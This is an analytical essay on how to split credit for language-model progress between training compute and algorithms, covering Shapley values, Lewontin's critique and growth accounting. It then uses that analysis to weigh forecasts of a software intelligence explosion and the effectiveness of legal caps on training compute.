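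People who ask about compute's share usually mean its share of the improvement from an older model to a newer one. Geneticists likewise stopped asking how many inches of a person's height came from genes and asked instead how much genes contributed to differences from the average height. Lewontin thought they had replaced one question with another without noticing, and that the new question has a general answer only when the effects of the causes add together.

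### Four corners of one comparison

To divide an improvement between two changes, one needs to know what each change would have done alone. Consider the move from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP to a modern transformer trained with 10²² FLOP. The scaling laws fitted by Gundlach and colleagues give a reducible loss for both designs at both budgets:

| | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
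| Modern transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

The right-hand column is an extrapolation, about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest training runs behind the fits.

From the top left corner to the bottom right, the reducible loss falls by a factor of 4.34. If the algorithm changes first, it reduces the loss by a factor of 1.20, and compute then reduces it by a factor of 3.61. If compute changes first, it contributes a factor of 2.52 and the algorithm a factor of 1.72. Because these factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the algorithm's share of the improvement is

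ln 1.20 / ln 4.34 ≈ 12% if the algorithm changes first,

ln 1.72 / ln 4.34 ≈ 37% if compute changes first.

Compute's share is therefore 88% if the extra compute comes last and 63% if it comes first. Both calculations are correct. About a quarter of the improvement happens only when the two changes are combined, and that quarter is counted toward whichever change comes last. Saying that the transformer makes extra compute more useful is the same as saying that extra compute makes the transformer more useful. If the two scaling laws had equal slopes, compute's share would be the same in both orders.

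The shares are less sensitive to errors in the slopes than the 3,360-fold total is. With the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, a steeper LSTM line that narrowed the gap between the exponents by 25% would lower the 37% share to 31%, and a flatter line that widened the gap by 25% would raise it to 43%. The 12% share would not change in either case.

The unit of measurement matters more. Instead of the logarithm of the reducible loss, one could use the loss itself or perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, perplexity falls from 193 at the first corner to 15 at the last.

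| Measure of improvement | Algorithm's share if it changes first | Algorithm's share if it changes last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of reducible loss | 12% | 37% | 25% |
| Loss | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Perplexity | 46% | 6% | 26% |

In plain loss, compute and the algorithm seem not to interact, because the transformer's lead is 0.56 at both ends of the compute range. This is a coincidence of the chosen budgets, since the lead is about 0.64 at 10¹⁹ FLOP. In perplexity they interact strongly, and each reduces the gain from the other, because whichever change comes first removes most of the perplexity and leaves little for the second. Whether two causes help or hinder each other can therefore depend on the unit.

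One reason to use the logarithm is that, for a given algorithm, equal steps in it always correspond to the same multiple of compute. Anyone who works with compute-equivalent gains has in effect already chosen it. But a company that sells a chatbot might care more about test scores or revenue, and would then divide the credit between compute and ideas differently for the same two models.

### Averaging over the orders

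The usual way to get a single number is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings. The members join one at a time in some order, and each gets credit for what they add. A member's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders.

Two factors can be added in only two orders. The algorithm's share of the fall in log reducible loss is 12% in one order and 37% in the other, which averages to about 25%, and compute gets the other 75%. This rule gives each factor what it would achieve alone plus half of the part that depends on both.

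The Shapley value divides credit so that the shares add up to the whole improvement, two factors that always contribute equally get equal credit, and a factor that never makes a difference gets none. It is the only rule that meets these requirements and one more, that when separate cases are added together, each factor's shares add up too. But the equal split of the joint part is a convention about fairness, and no experiment on neural networks could show that it should be 70 to 30 instead.

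The division of credit can also depend on how we count the factors. Suppose a result requires an algorithm, chips and electricity. Each then gets a third of the credit. If we count chips and electricity together as compute, the algorithm's share rises to half, although nothing about the result has changed.

Credit can be assigned in the order in which the changes happened. Gundlach's compute trend implies that a notable model in 2017 used about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If developers increased compute to that level with LSTMs, then switched to transformers and went on to 10²² FLOP, the switch accounts for about 22% of the fall in log reducible loss. This describes the sequence fairly, but it credits compute with all the improvement after 2017, including the part that occurred only because developers were by then training transformers.

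*Algorithmic progress in language models* uses the Shapley value to divide the fall in predicted perplexity from one model to another among four factors: the number of parameters, the amount of data, and how efficiently algorithms use each. The Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over the 24 orders in which the factors can change. The table adds the contributions of the first two factors together as compute and those of the last two as algorithms.

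| Older model | Newer model | Compute | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 21% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

The paper puts compute's share at about 60 to 95% and algorithms' share at 5 to 40% across all the pairs it examined. Algorithms' share is smaller for more recent pairs. Ho's team thinks this is most likely because spending on compute accelerated, not because algorithmic progress slowed.

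The same paper also divides the credit for growth in effective compute. It estimates that compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023 while algorithms contributed a factor of 22,000, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of that growth. This is at the bottom of the other range, which measures compute's share of the fall in perplexity.

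Neither accounts for the transformer's steeper scaling law, because the equation behind both makes the gain from algorithms depend only on the date. The 21% for the move from the 2016 LSTM to the 2018 transformer therefore reflects about two years of average progress and doesn't measure those two designs. Averaging over orders can't recover an interaction that the equation leaves out. Ho's team acknowledged that it might have undervalued the transformer if the design also gave developers a good way to use more compute.

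Erdil and Besiroglu applied the same method to image recognition and got a more even split. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they attributed 25 to 70% of the improvement to algorithms, 30 to 55% to compute and 10 to 30% to data.

### A share depends on the range of budgets

Lewontin mainly criticized the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variation in a population into a part for each cause and a part for their interaction. He objected that the result is specific to that population, because it depends on which genes and environments the population contains. He thought geneticists should instead study the norm of reaction, which gives the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The scaling laws of several algorithms, plotted on one graph, are a norm of reaction with algorithms in place of genes and compute in place of environment.

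The fitted laws show how large the problem is. Imagine a collection of models, half of them LSTMs and half modern transformers, with training budgets spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. An analysis of variance of their log reducible loss gives these shares:

| Range of budgets (FLOP) | Algorithm | Compute | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 80% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 10¹⁶ to 10²² | 24% | 74% | 2% |

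Both rows use the same two scaling laws. A statistician would conclude from the first collection that the choice of algorithm matters four times as much as compute, and from the second that compute matters three times as much as the choice of algorithm. Each conclusion is correct for its own collection, but neither is a general fact about LSTMs and transformers.

The small interaction terms are also misleading. In the wider range, the interaction accounts for only 2% of the variance, yet changing the order of events there moves the algorithm's share from 12% to 37%. Variance averages squared deviations, so a moderate interaction looks negligible beside the larger effects. Lewontin also warned that a small interaction term doesn't prove that causes add, because most populations live in a narrow range of environments, where even strongly curved or crossing lines can look parallel.

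He also warned that removing a source of variation need not reduce the total variance. Removing every LSTM from the wider collection would eliminate the differences between algorithms but leave the variance almost the same. Transformers respond more strongly to compute than LSTMs do, and this makes up for the variation removed.

In real populations, genes and environments may also be correlated. Lewontin gives the example of a heat-sensitive animal that seeks cooler places. Laboratories likewise choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, which causes the bias that Whitfill described in estimates based on published models.

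Northcott accepts that one cause may be responsible for more of the variation in a population than another, but argues that analysis of variance is a poor measure of the relative strength of causes and that biologists should replace it.

### The same models, progressing at 63% a year or not at all

The same sequence of models can also show fast progress or none, depending on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, all built by the same recipe and trained with more compute each year. Their compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, or about 19-fold in six years. Their gain over ordinary transformers is always 2, so its growth rate is zero.

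The first figure shows only that LSTMs fall further behind as budgets grow, not that anyone is discovering better algorithms.

The estimate of zero progress depends on their assumption that a mixture of experts always halves the compute needed. If the gain instead grew with scale as Krajewski's and Tian's teams estimated, and compute rose 4.1-fold a year, the same models would show progress of roughly 9 to 15% a year against ordinary transformers. Progress would still be zero if measured against the models' own recipe.

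Choosing a reference algorithm is equivalent to choosing an order of events. Measured first in LSTM compute, the earlier move from an LSTM with 10¹⁶ FLOP to a transformer with 10²² FLOP increases effective compute 3.3-billion-fold, because an LSTM would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the final model. Actual compute contributed a factor of a million, and the algorithm contributed a factor of about 3,300, or 37% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

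Measured in transformer compute, the starting model is only as good as a transformer trained with 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so effective compute has grown 7.1-million-fold. Actual compute again supplied a factor of a million, but the algorithm supplied only a factor of 7.1, or 12%. These are the two shares from the four-corner table, so a researcher who picks a reference algorithm also picks an order, perhaps without realising it.

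The LSTM is a sensible baseline for measuring how much compute the transformer saved. But a forecaster estimating how fast algorithms are improving should use a current algorithm as the baseline, because developers have already switched to transformers and can't get the same gain again.

### Growth accounting in economics

Economists who study the growth of whole countries have a standard method for dividing credit, known as growth accounting. In its simplest form,

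growth of output = s × growth of capital + (1 − s) × growth of labour + residual,

where s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. The last term is the Solow residual, named after the economist Robert Solow. Economists can't observe it directly. They calculate it as the growth that capital and labour leave unexplained, and often treat it as a measure of technological progress. The economist Moses Abramovitz, in *Search for the Sources of Growth*, called it a lower bound on economists' ignorance about the sources of growth.

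For the LSTM and transformer, the equivalent equation is

fall in log reducible loss = α × growth in log compute + residual,

where α is the scaling exponent. If α is 0.067, the LSTM's exponent, the residual is 37% of the improvement. If it is 0.093, the transformer's, the residual is 12%. Economists face a similar choice when capital's share of income changes during the period they study, and a common solution is to average the shares at the beginning and the end. The average of the two exponents is 0.080, which gives a residual of 25%, the same as the Shapley value. Economists' usual compromise and the one from game theory therefore agree in this case, but both are still compromises.

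Growth accounting has had critics for decades. Richard Nelson asked in the subtitle of *Recent Exercises in Growth Accounting* (1973) whether such exercises offered new understanding or were a dead end. According to *Technology and Growth*, Jane Sneddon Little's 1997 review in Issues in Science and Technology, Nelson argued in a 1981 essay that dividing up the credit makes little sense if capital, education and technology are complements, because growth in one raises the contribution of the others. For example, new machines bring new technology into a factory, and educated workers help it spread.

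Credit can sometimes be divided between inputs even when they complement each other. In the simplest growth models, output is a product of powers of capital and labour, multiplied by a factor for technology. Each input makes the other more productive, but the logarithm of output is a sum of separate terms, so the growth rate can be divided among them. A scale-invariant algorithm is like the technology factor in these models. Credit is harder to divide when technology changes the powers themselves, and the transformer is like this kind of technology.

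Another difficulty is that the inputs affect each other's growth. Hulten's *Growth Accounting* describes how the field moved from simply dividing growth between capital and productivity to a fuller account in which the two interact and neither grows independently of the rest of the economy. For example, a better technology makes investment more profitable, so companies build more factories. The simple method attributes the growth from those factories to capital, even though the technology led companies to build them.

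AI companies likewise buy more chips when better algorithms make training runs more rewarding. The effect of removing the transformer therefore depends on whether we assume compute stays at its actual level or falls too. The fitted scaling laws are enough to estimate the effect if compute stays fixed, but estimating it if compute falls also requires a theory of how companies invest.

### Questions that have answers

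The strongest reply to Lewontin is that people rarely need to divide the credit. A developer wants to know how well a given algorithm would perform with a given compute budget, and that question has an answer even when compute and algorithms interact strongly. Each cell of the four-corner table describes a model that someone could train, at least in principle. Lewontin would not object, since a complete table of this kind is the norm of reaction he recommended.

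AI researchers can also fill in more of the table than geneticists or economists can, because they can train an old network on a new chip, whereas nobody can rerun the twentieth century with the technology of 1900 and the factories of 2000. Karpathy filled in part of such a table when he rebuilt the 1989 network with modern techniques. So did the programmers who ran old software for logical problems on new computers and new software on old ones. In the programmers' test, the two combinations did about equally well, so the Shapley value would give hardware and software about half the credit each, regardless of how much of the improvement needed both.

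Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to answer questions about small changes. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. The elasticity of reducible loss with respect to compute is the scaling exponent with a minus sign. Using 1% more compute lowers an LSTM's reducible loss by about 0.067% and a transformer's by about 0.093%. These figures help a developer decide whether to buy more chips, but they are not shares of the credit.

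In some comparisons the interaction is too small to matter. For example, the modern transformer and the 2017-style transformer have nearly equal exponents. According to the rounded fits, the newer components account for at most about 5% of the fall in log reducible loss between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP, whether they are added before or after the increase in compute. It's therefore reasonable to credit compute with nearly all of the fall. Patel and Han likewise found that separate effects for recipes and data explained most of the differences in their scores, though only over a narrow range of budgets.

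Whether compute or the algorithm contributed more can also be clear when their exact shares are not. In the move from the LSTM at 10¹⁶ FLOP to the transformer at 10²², compute's share is above half in all three units, whichever changes first. But between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, the algorithm's share of the fall in log reducible loss is 46% if it changes first and 61% if it changes last, so which contributed more depends on the order.

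The same distinctions apply to the revival of neural networks around 2012:

| Question | Is it well posed? | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| How much did dropout improve a network like AlexNet on the same hardware? | Yes | An ablation, which found that the error fell from 48.6% to 42.4% |
| How well could a network as small as the one from 1989 perform with modern techniques? | Yes | Karpathy's reconstruction, in which the error fell from 4.09% to 1.59% |
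| How well would the methods of 1989 have done on ImageNet with AlexNet's compute? | Yes | Training the old design on ImageNet at several sizes |
| When would neural networks have succeeded without graphics chips? | Yes, but the answer is uncertain | Assumptions about what researchers and chipmakers would have done instead |
| Did compute matter more than ideas? | Only for a stated pair of methods and budgets | The same ranking in both orders |
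| What percentage of the improvement was due to compute? | Only with a stated unit and a rule for the joint part | All four corners, and agreement on the rule |
| What percentage of AlexNet's accuracy came from its chips? | No | Nothing could answer it, since the chips and the algorithm were both necessary |

The third question is probably the most useful for the dispute between Sutton and Brooks. It keeps the data and budget the same and changes only the ideas, so the result would not depend on how anyone divides credit. Sutton's view suggests old methods would have done well with enough compute, while Brooks's list of human contributions suggests they would have fallen well short. A researcher could run the test very cheaply on modern chips. The main difficulty would be deciding which techniques count as 1989 techniques, since the old design has to change to handle large colour photographs.

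## What happens to algorithmic progress if training compute stops growing

If AI systems could do all the research at an AI company, the company could run thousands of copies of them, but it could not get new chips nearly as fast. Progress would then have to come mostly from better ideas, so a forecast depends on how much of past progress better ideas would have produced without growing compute. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software, the improved systems do more research, and the cycle gets faster on the same hardware.

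### The returns to research

Eth and Davidson explain the idea with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, because researchers have already used the easiest ideas. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many more papers it takes.

| Doubling of efficiency | Papers needed, slowing case | Months, slowing case | Papers needed, accelerating case | Months, accelerating case |
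|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only 8 months in total. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress before then, but don't know how far away those limits are.

Models of the explosion turn on a parameter called r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Since the AI workforce has also doubled, the time it takes changes by a factor of

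2^(1/r − 1).

The threshold for an explosion is an r of 1. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and if r is 3, each takes 37% less time.

Researchers commonly estimate r from past growth rates:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input.

Eth and Davidson collected such estimates for several fields. The central values run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that check logical formulas, with 1.4 for image recognition. For AI software as a whole, their best guess was roughly 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware, mainly because researchers need compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this need as one of the strongest objections to an explosion. The lower range includes the threshold, so even a modest bias in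 r could change the forecast.

Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. Their model multiplies r by two more factors: how much extra research effort a more capable AI provides, and how much more capable an AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product of all three is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without more outside inputs. With an r of 1, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities would have to raise research productivity by 15% for this to happen. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points on the index, which is only about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the gain was even that large. But the effect of each point has probably been growing, so the calculation doesn't rule out an acceleration soon.

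The growth of research input is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and algorithms are not improving correspondingly faster, r is lower than 1.

### Why past growth may overstate r

If a few ideas become more valuable as compute grows, measured algorithmic efficiency rises even when nobody finds anything new. This increases the numerator of r without changing the denominator, so the estimate of r is too high for a world in which compute has stopped growing.

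Forethought estimated the size of this effect in August 2026, using the November 2025 version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. With compute growing as it actually did, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of that 155-fold gain comes from the transformer. By the latest fits, replacing the LSTM with a transformer gives a 26- to 91-fold gain at that budget, depending on which model's compute is held fixed. Everything else therefore contributed a factor of very roughly 2 to 6 over the eight years.

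The table shows what several rates of progress imply for r if research input triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume.

| Estimate of progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| Older version of the Gundlach paper, growing compute | 3.3-fold | 1.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3-fold | 1.0 |
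| Older version of the Gundlach paper, fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9-fold | 0.6 |
| Patel and Han's recipes and data, small fixed budgets | 1.57-fold | 0.4 |

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, an r of 0.6 would also raise the threshold from a 15% gain in research productivity per point of capability to about 26%.

A forum post, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, concludes from the Gundlach paper that a software-only explosion is unlikely, or would at least be quite slow. The fixed-compute figure supports this less directly than it appears to, because a fixed budget limits the gains only if it is too small for the new algorithms' advantage to appear. A budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP is close to what a notable model used in 2017, so the 155-fold gain applies to a world where training runs stopped growing around then. If the budget had instead been fixed at the 2025 level all along, the same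 series of algorithms would have given the full 21,400-fold gain.

If compute stopped growing now, the largest training runs would stay at or above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the forecast for algorithmic progress depends on how many undiscovered algorithms work well at that scale. Forethought imagines a separate pool of possible improvements at each level of compute. Past progress may have been fast because growing compute kept opening new pools, in which case researchers with fixed compute would exhaust the one they had. Eth and Davidson raised the same worry in 2025. But a pool that opens only at a very large scale could also be much richer than the earlier ones. An intelligence explosion that began when training runs used 10³² FLOP might find many algorithms that are useless at 10²⁷. Forethought therefore thinks scale-dependence could move a forecast in either direction. Some measurements support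 the case for slower progress, while the case for richer pools rests mostly on analogies, such as the human brain being largely a scaled-up primate brain.

### Two corrections that pull in opposite directions

In the February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho weighed two corrections to earlier estimates of r. Those estimates assumed that efficiency improves 3-fold a year, while Ho's best guess is 10-fold. Ho expects this change to raise r several-fold, though by the formula above it would only about double r (ln 10/ln 3 ≈ 2.1). Correcting for scale-dependence would lower r, because the models Ho reviewed credit research with gains that came from larger training runs.

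Forethought's fixed-compute figures would roughly halve r, so the two corrections together would leave it near 1. This estimate is rough because the halving is based on small models' loss on text, while the 10-fold guess covers every stage of training.

Ho finds an explosion less likely than before but doesn't rule it out. Researchers might find algorithms that work much better at the compute they already have, or many small improvements that help at every scale. Ho suspects that such discoveries are hard, since human researchers would otherwise have made them already, but thinks a huge number of AI researchers might succeed. Better data could also keep progress going. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before the review without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Ho estimates about a 15% chance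 of a 100,000-fold gain in software within a year if AI research became automated.

### Comparing each year's algorithms at last year's scale

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale-dependence inflates r but argues that the effect is probably small. The size of the bias depends on how much compute grows between when an algorithm is discovered and when its gain is measured.

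Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose mixture of experts gives a 1.1x gain when researchers discover it and a 4x gain after training runs have grown a thousandfold. Someone who measures only at the end will credit researchers with the 4x gain, although it would have been 1.1x if compute had stayed fixed. Since r depends on growth rates, the relevant comparison is between those, and there the researchers' contribution is overstated about 15-fold.

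Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress differently, by comparing each new model with the algorithms of the year before. In the second example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. From the scaling curve of the 2025 algorithms, it estimates that they would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The gain is

10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.

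To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company should train a scaled-down model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is

(2.5 × 10²⁵) / 10²⁵ = 2.5.

The two gains are close, but the difference could determine whether r is above the threshold for an explosion. If research input triples in the year, the first gain (3.3 before rounding) implies an r of 1.10, which is above the threshold, while the second implies 0.83, which is below it.

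Measuring more often shrinks the bias. Suppose the improvement in this example arrives evenly through the year, and the company compares old and new algorithms every three months. Compute then grows about 1.3-fold between comparisons, and the overstatement of r falls from 31% to about 7%. Davidson thinks companies probably measure every few months.

This reply works best for companies' internal figures. Most public estimates of r use published models from many years, and the equations behind them usually leave out scale-dependence, so they may contain much more of the bias. Frequent measurement also can't show whether researchers would keep finding new algorithms at the same rate if compute stopped growing. If larger compute budgets make new ideas possible to find, the rate of discovery a company measures each month will still depend partly on its growing budget.

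Outsiders can't check Davidson's guess about how companies measure progress. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute much of the disagreement among experts to the lack of strong evidence. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and Forethought research fellow James Tillman discuss the case for making companies' data public. Davidson's November article asks companies to publish the data needed to judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely. The corrected calculation needs the scaling curve of the previous year's algorithms and the performance of the new algorithms at the previous year's compute. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, the training compute of models released since 2024, and a breakdown of research spending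 between staff, experiments and running AI systems.

### When better algorithms have too little compute to use

Re-measuring r would not be enough if better algorithms stopped improving capability altogether. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* deals with this in an appendix. The usual model of capability is

C = A × T,

where A stands for algorithms and T for training compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider it clearly wrong, given the evidence that algorithms have favoured large scales. Their extreme alternative replaces A with the smaller of A and T:

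C = min(A, T) × T.

| Algorithms, A | Training compute, T | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

From the second row to the third, algorithms improve tenfold, but capability under the alternative model stays at T², or 10,000. If that model is right, AI researchers' discoveries would not make AI more capable until someone built more data centres, and no value of r would produce an explosion in capability.

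The last row shows how the usual method of measurement could hide this. A researcher who assumes that the first model is correct would calculate A by dividing capability by compute. If the alternative model is correct instead, the result is 100 in the third row and 200 in the fourth, so algorithmic efficiency seems to have doubled even though only compute has grown.

Cunningham and colleagues don't conclude that the world is like this. Algorithms may have favoured large scales because companies were increasing compute and wanted ideas that would use it. Nobody had much incentive to develop an algorithm for amounts of compute that didn't exist, or any way to test it. If compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of what they have, as university groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, where the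 direction of invention responds to what is scarce. Rapid self-improvement on fixed hardware might still be possible, but only after this change of direction.

Patel and Han's experiment gives this idea limited support. Newer recipes and data kept improving performance at small, fixed compute budgets. But progress was slow, even though many university researchers had small budgets throughout and good reasons to use them well. If a company directed AI researchers to work with fixed compute, they might do better because there would be far more of them.

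Each new generation of AI can take months to train, which would limit the speed of the cycle. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. But if those gains depend on scale, using less compute in each run would shrink them. If they grew with compute as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, a run with a tenth of the compute would have a gain only about 40 to 50% as large.

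### Legal caps on training compute

If algorithms improve at the same rate at every scale, a legal cap on the size of training runs becomes weaker every year. According to Forethought, the proposed treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would match what today's algorithms could do with 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The drafters therefore also want to prohibit some research on algorithms, though they call such bans "controversial and normally a bad idea".

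If most past gains depended on growing compute, the cap would limit AI capabilities for longer. At Forethought's fixed-compute rate, a training run at the cap five years from now would perform only as well as a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's algorithms, and the case for banning research would be weaker. But Forethought derived that rate from compute budgets a million times smaller than the cap, and most of the gain it measured came from the transformer, which developers already have. The rate of progress at 10²⁴ FLOP could be higher or lower.

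Scale-dependence makes plans to slow research less effective if compute keeps growing. The *AI 2040* proposal would let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while trying to slow algorithmic progress. Forethought argues that delayed ideas become both more valuable and easier to find as compute grows, so an idea that would give a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain by the time someone discovers it. If the gain grew as fast as the transformer's gain over the LSTM, this millionfold increase in compute would multiply it by about 50 to 220.

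If an idea's gain grows with scale, the idea becomes more valuable when it is delayed. It is less certain that delayed ideas become easier to find, because the transformer's lead in loss hardly changes between small and large compute budgets. But larger budgets would also open new pools of ideas, and regulators would have to slow research in all of them.

Davidson's reply suggests that a cap on training runs would be less reliable. If companies' recent estimates are nearly right for fixed compute, algorithms would keep improving under a cap at close to the measured rate, and automated research could speed up that improvement. Directed technical change would also weaken a cap, because a lasting limit would reward anyone who found algorithms that perform well just below it. Eth and Davidson expect rules based on counting compute to become outdated quickly during a software intelligence explosion.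 They recommend that regulators also monitor companies' research and test the most powerful systems companies use internally, including unreleased ones.
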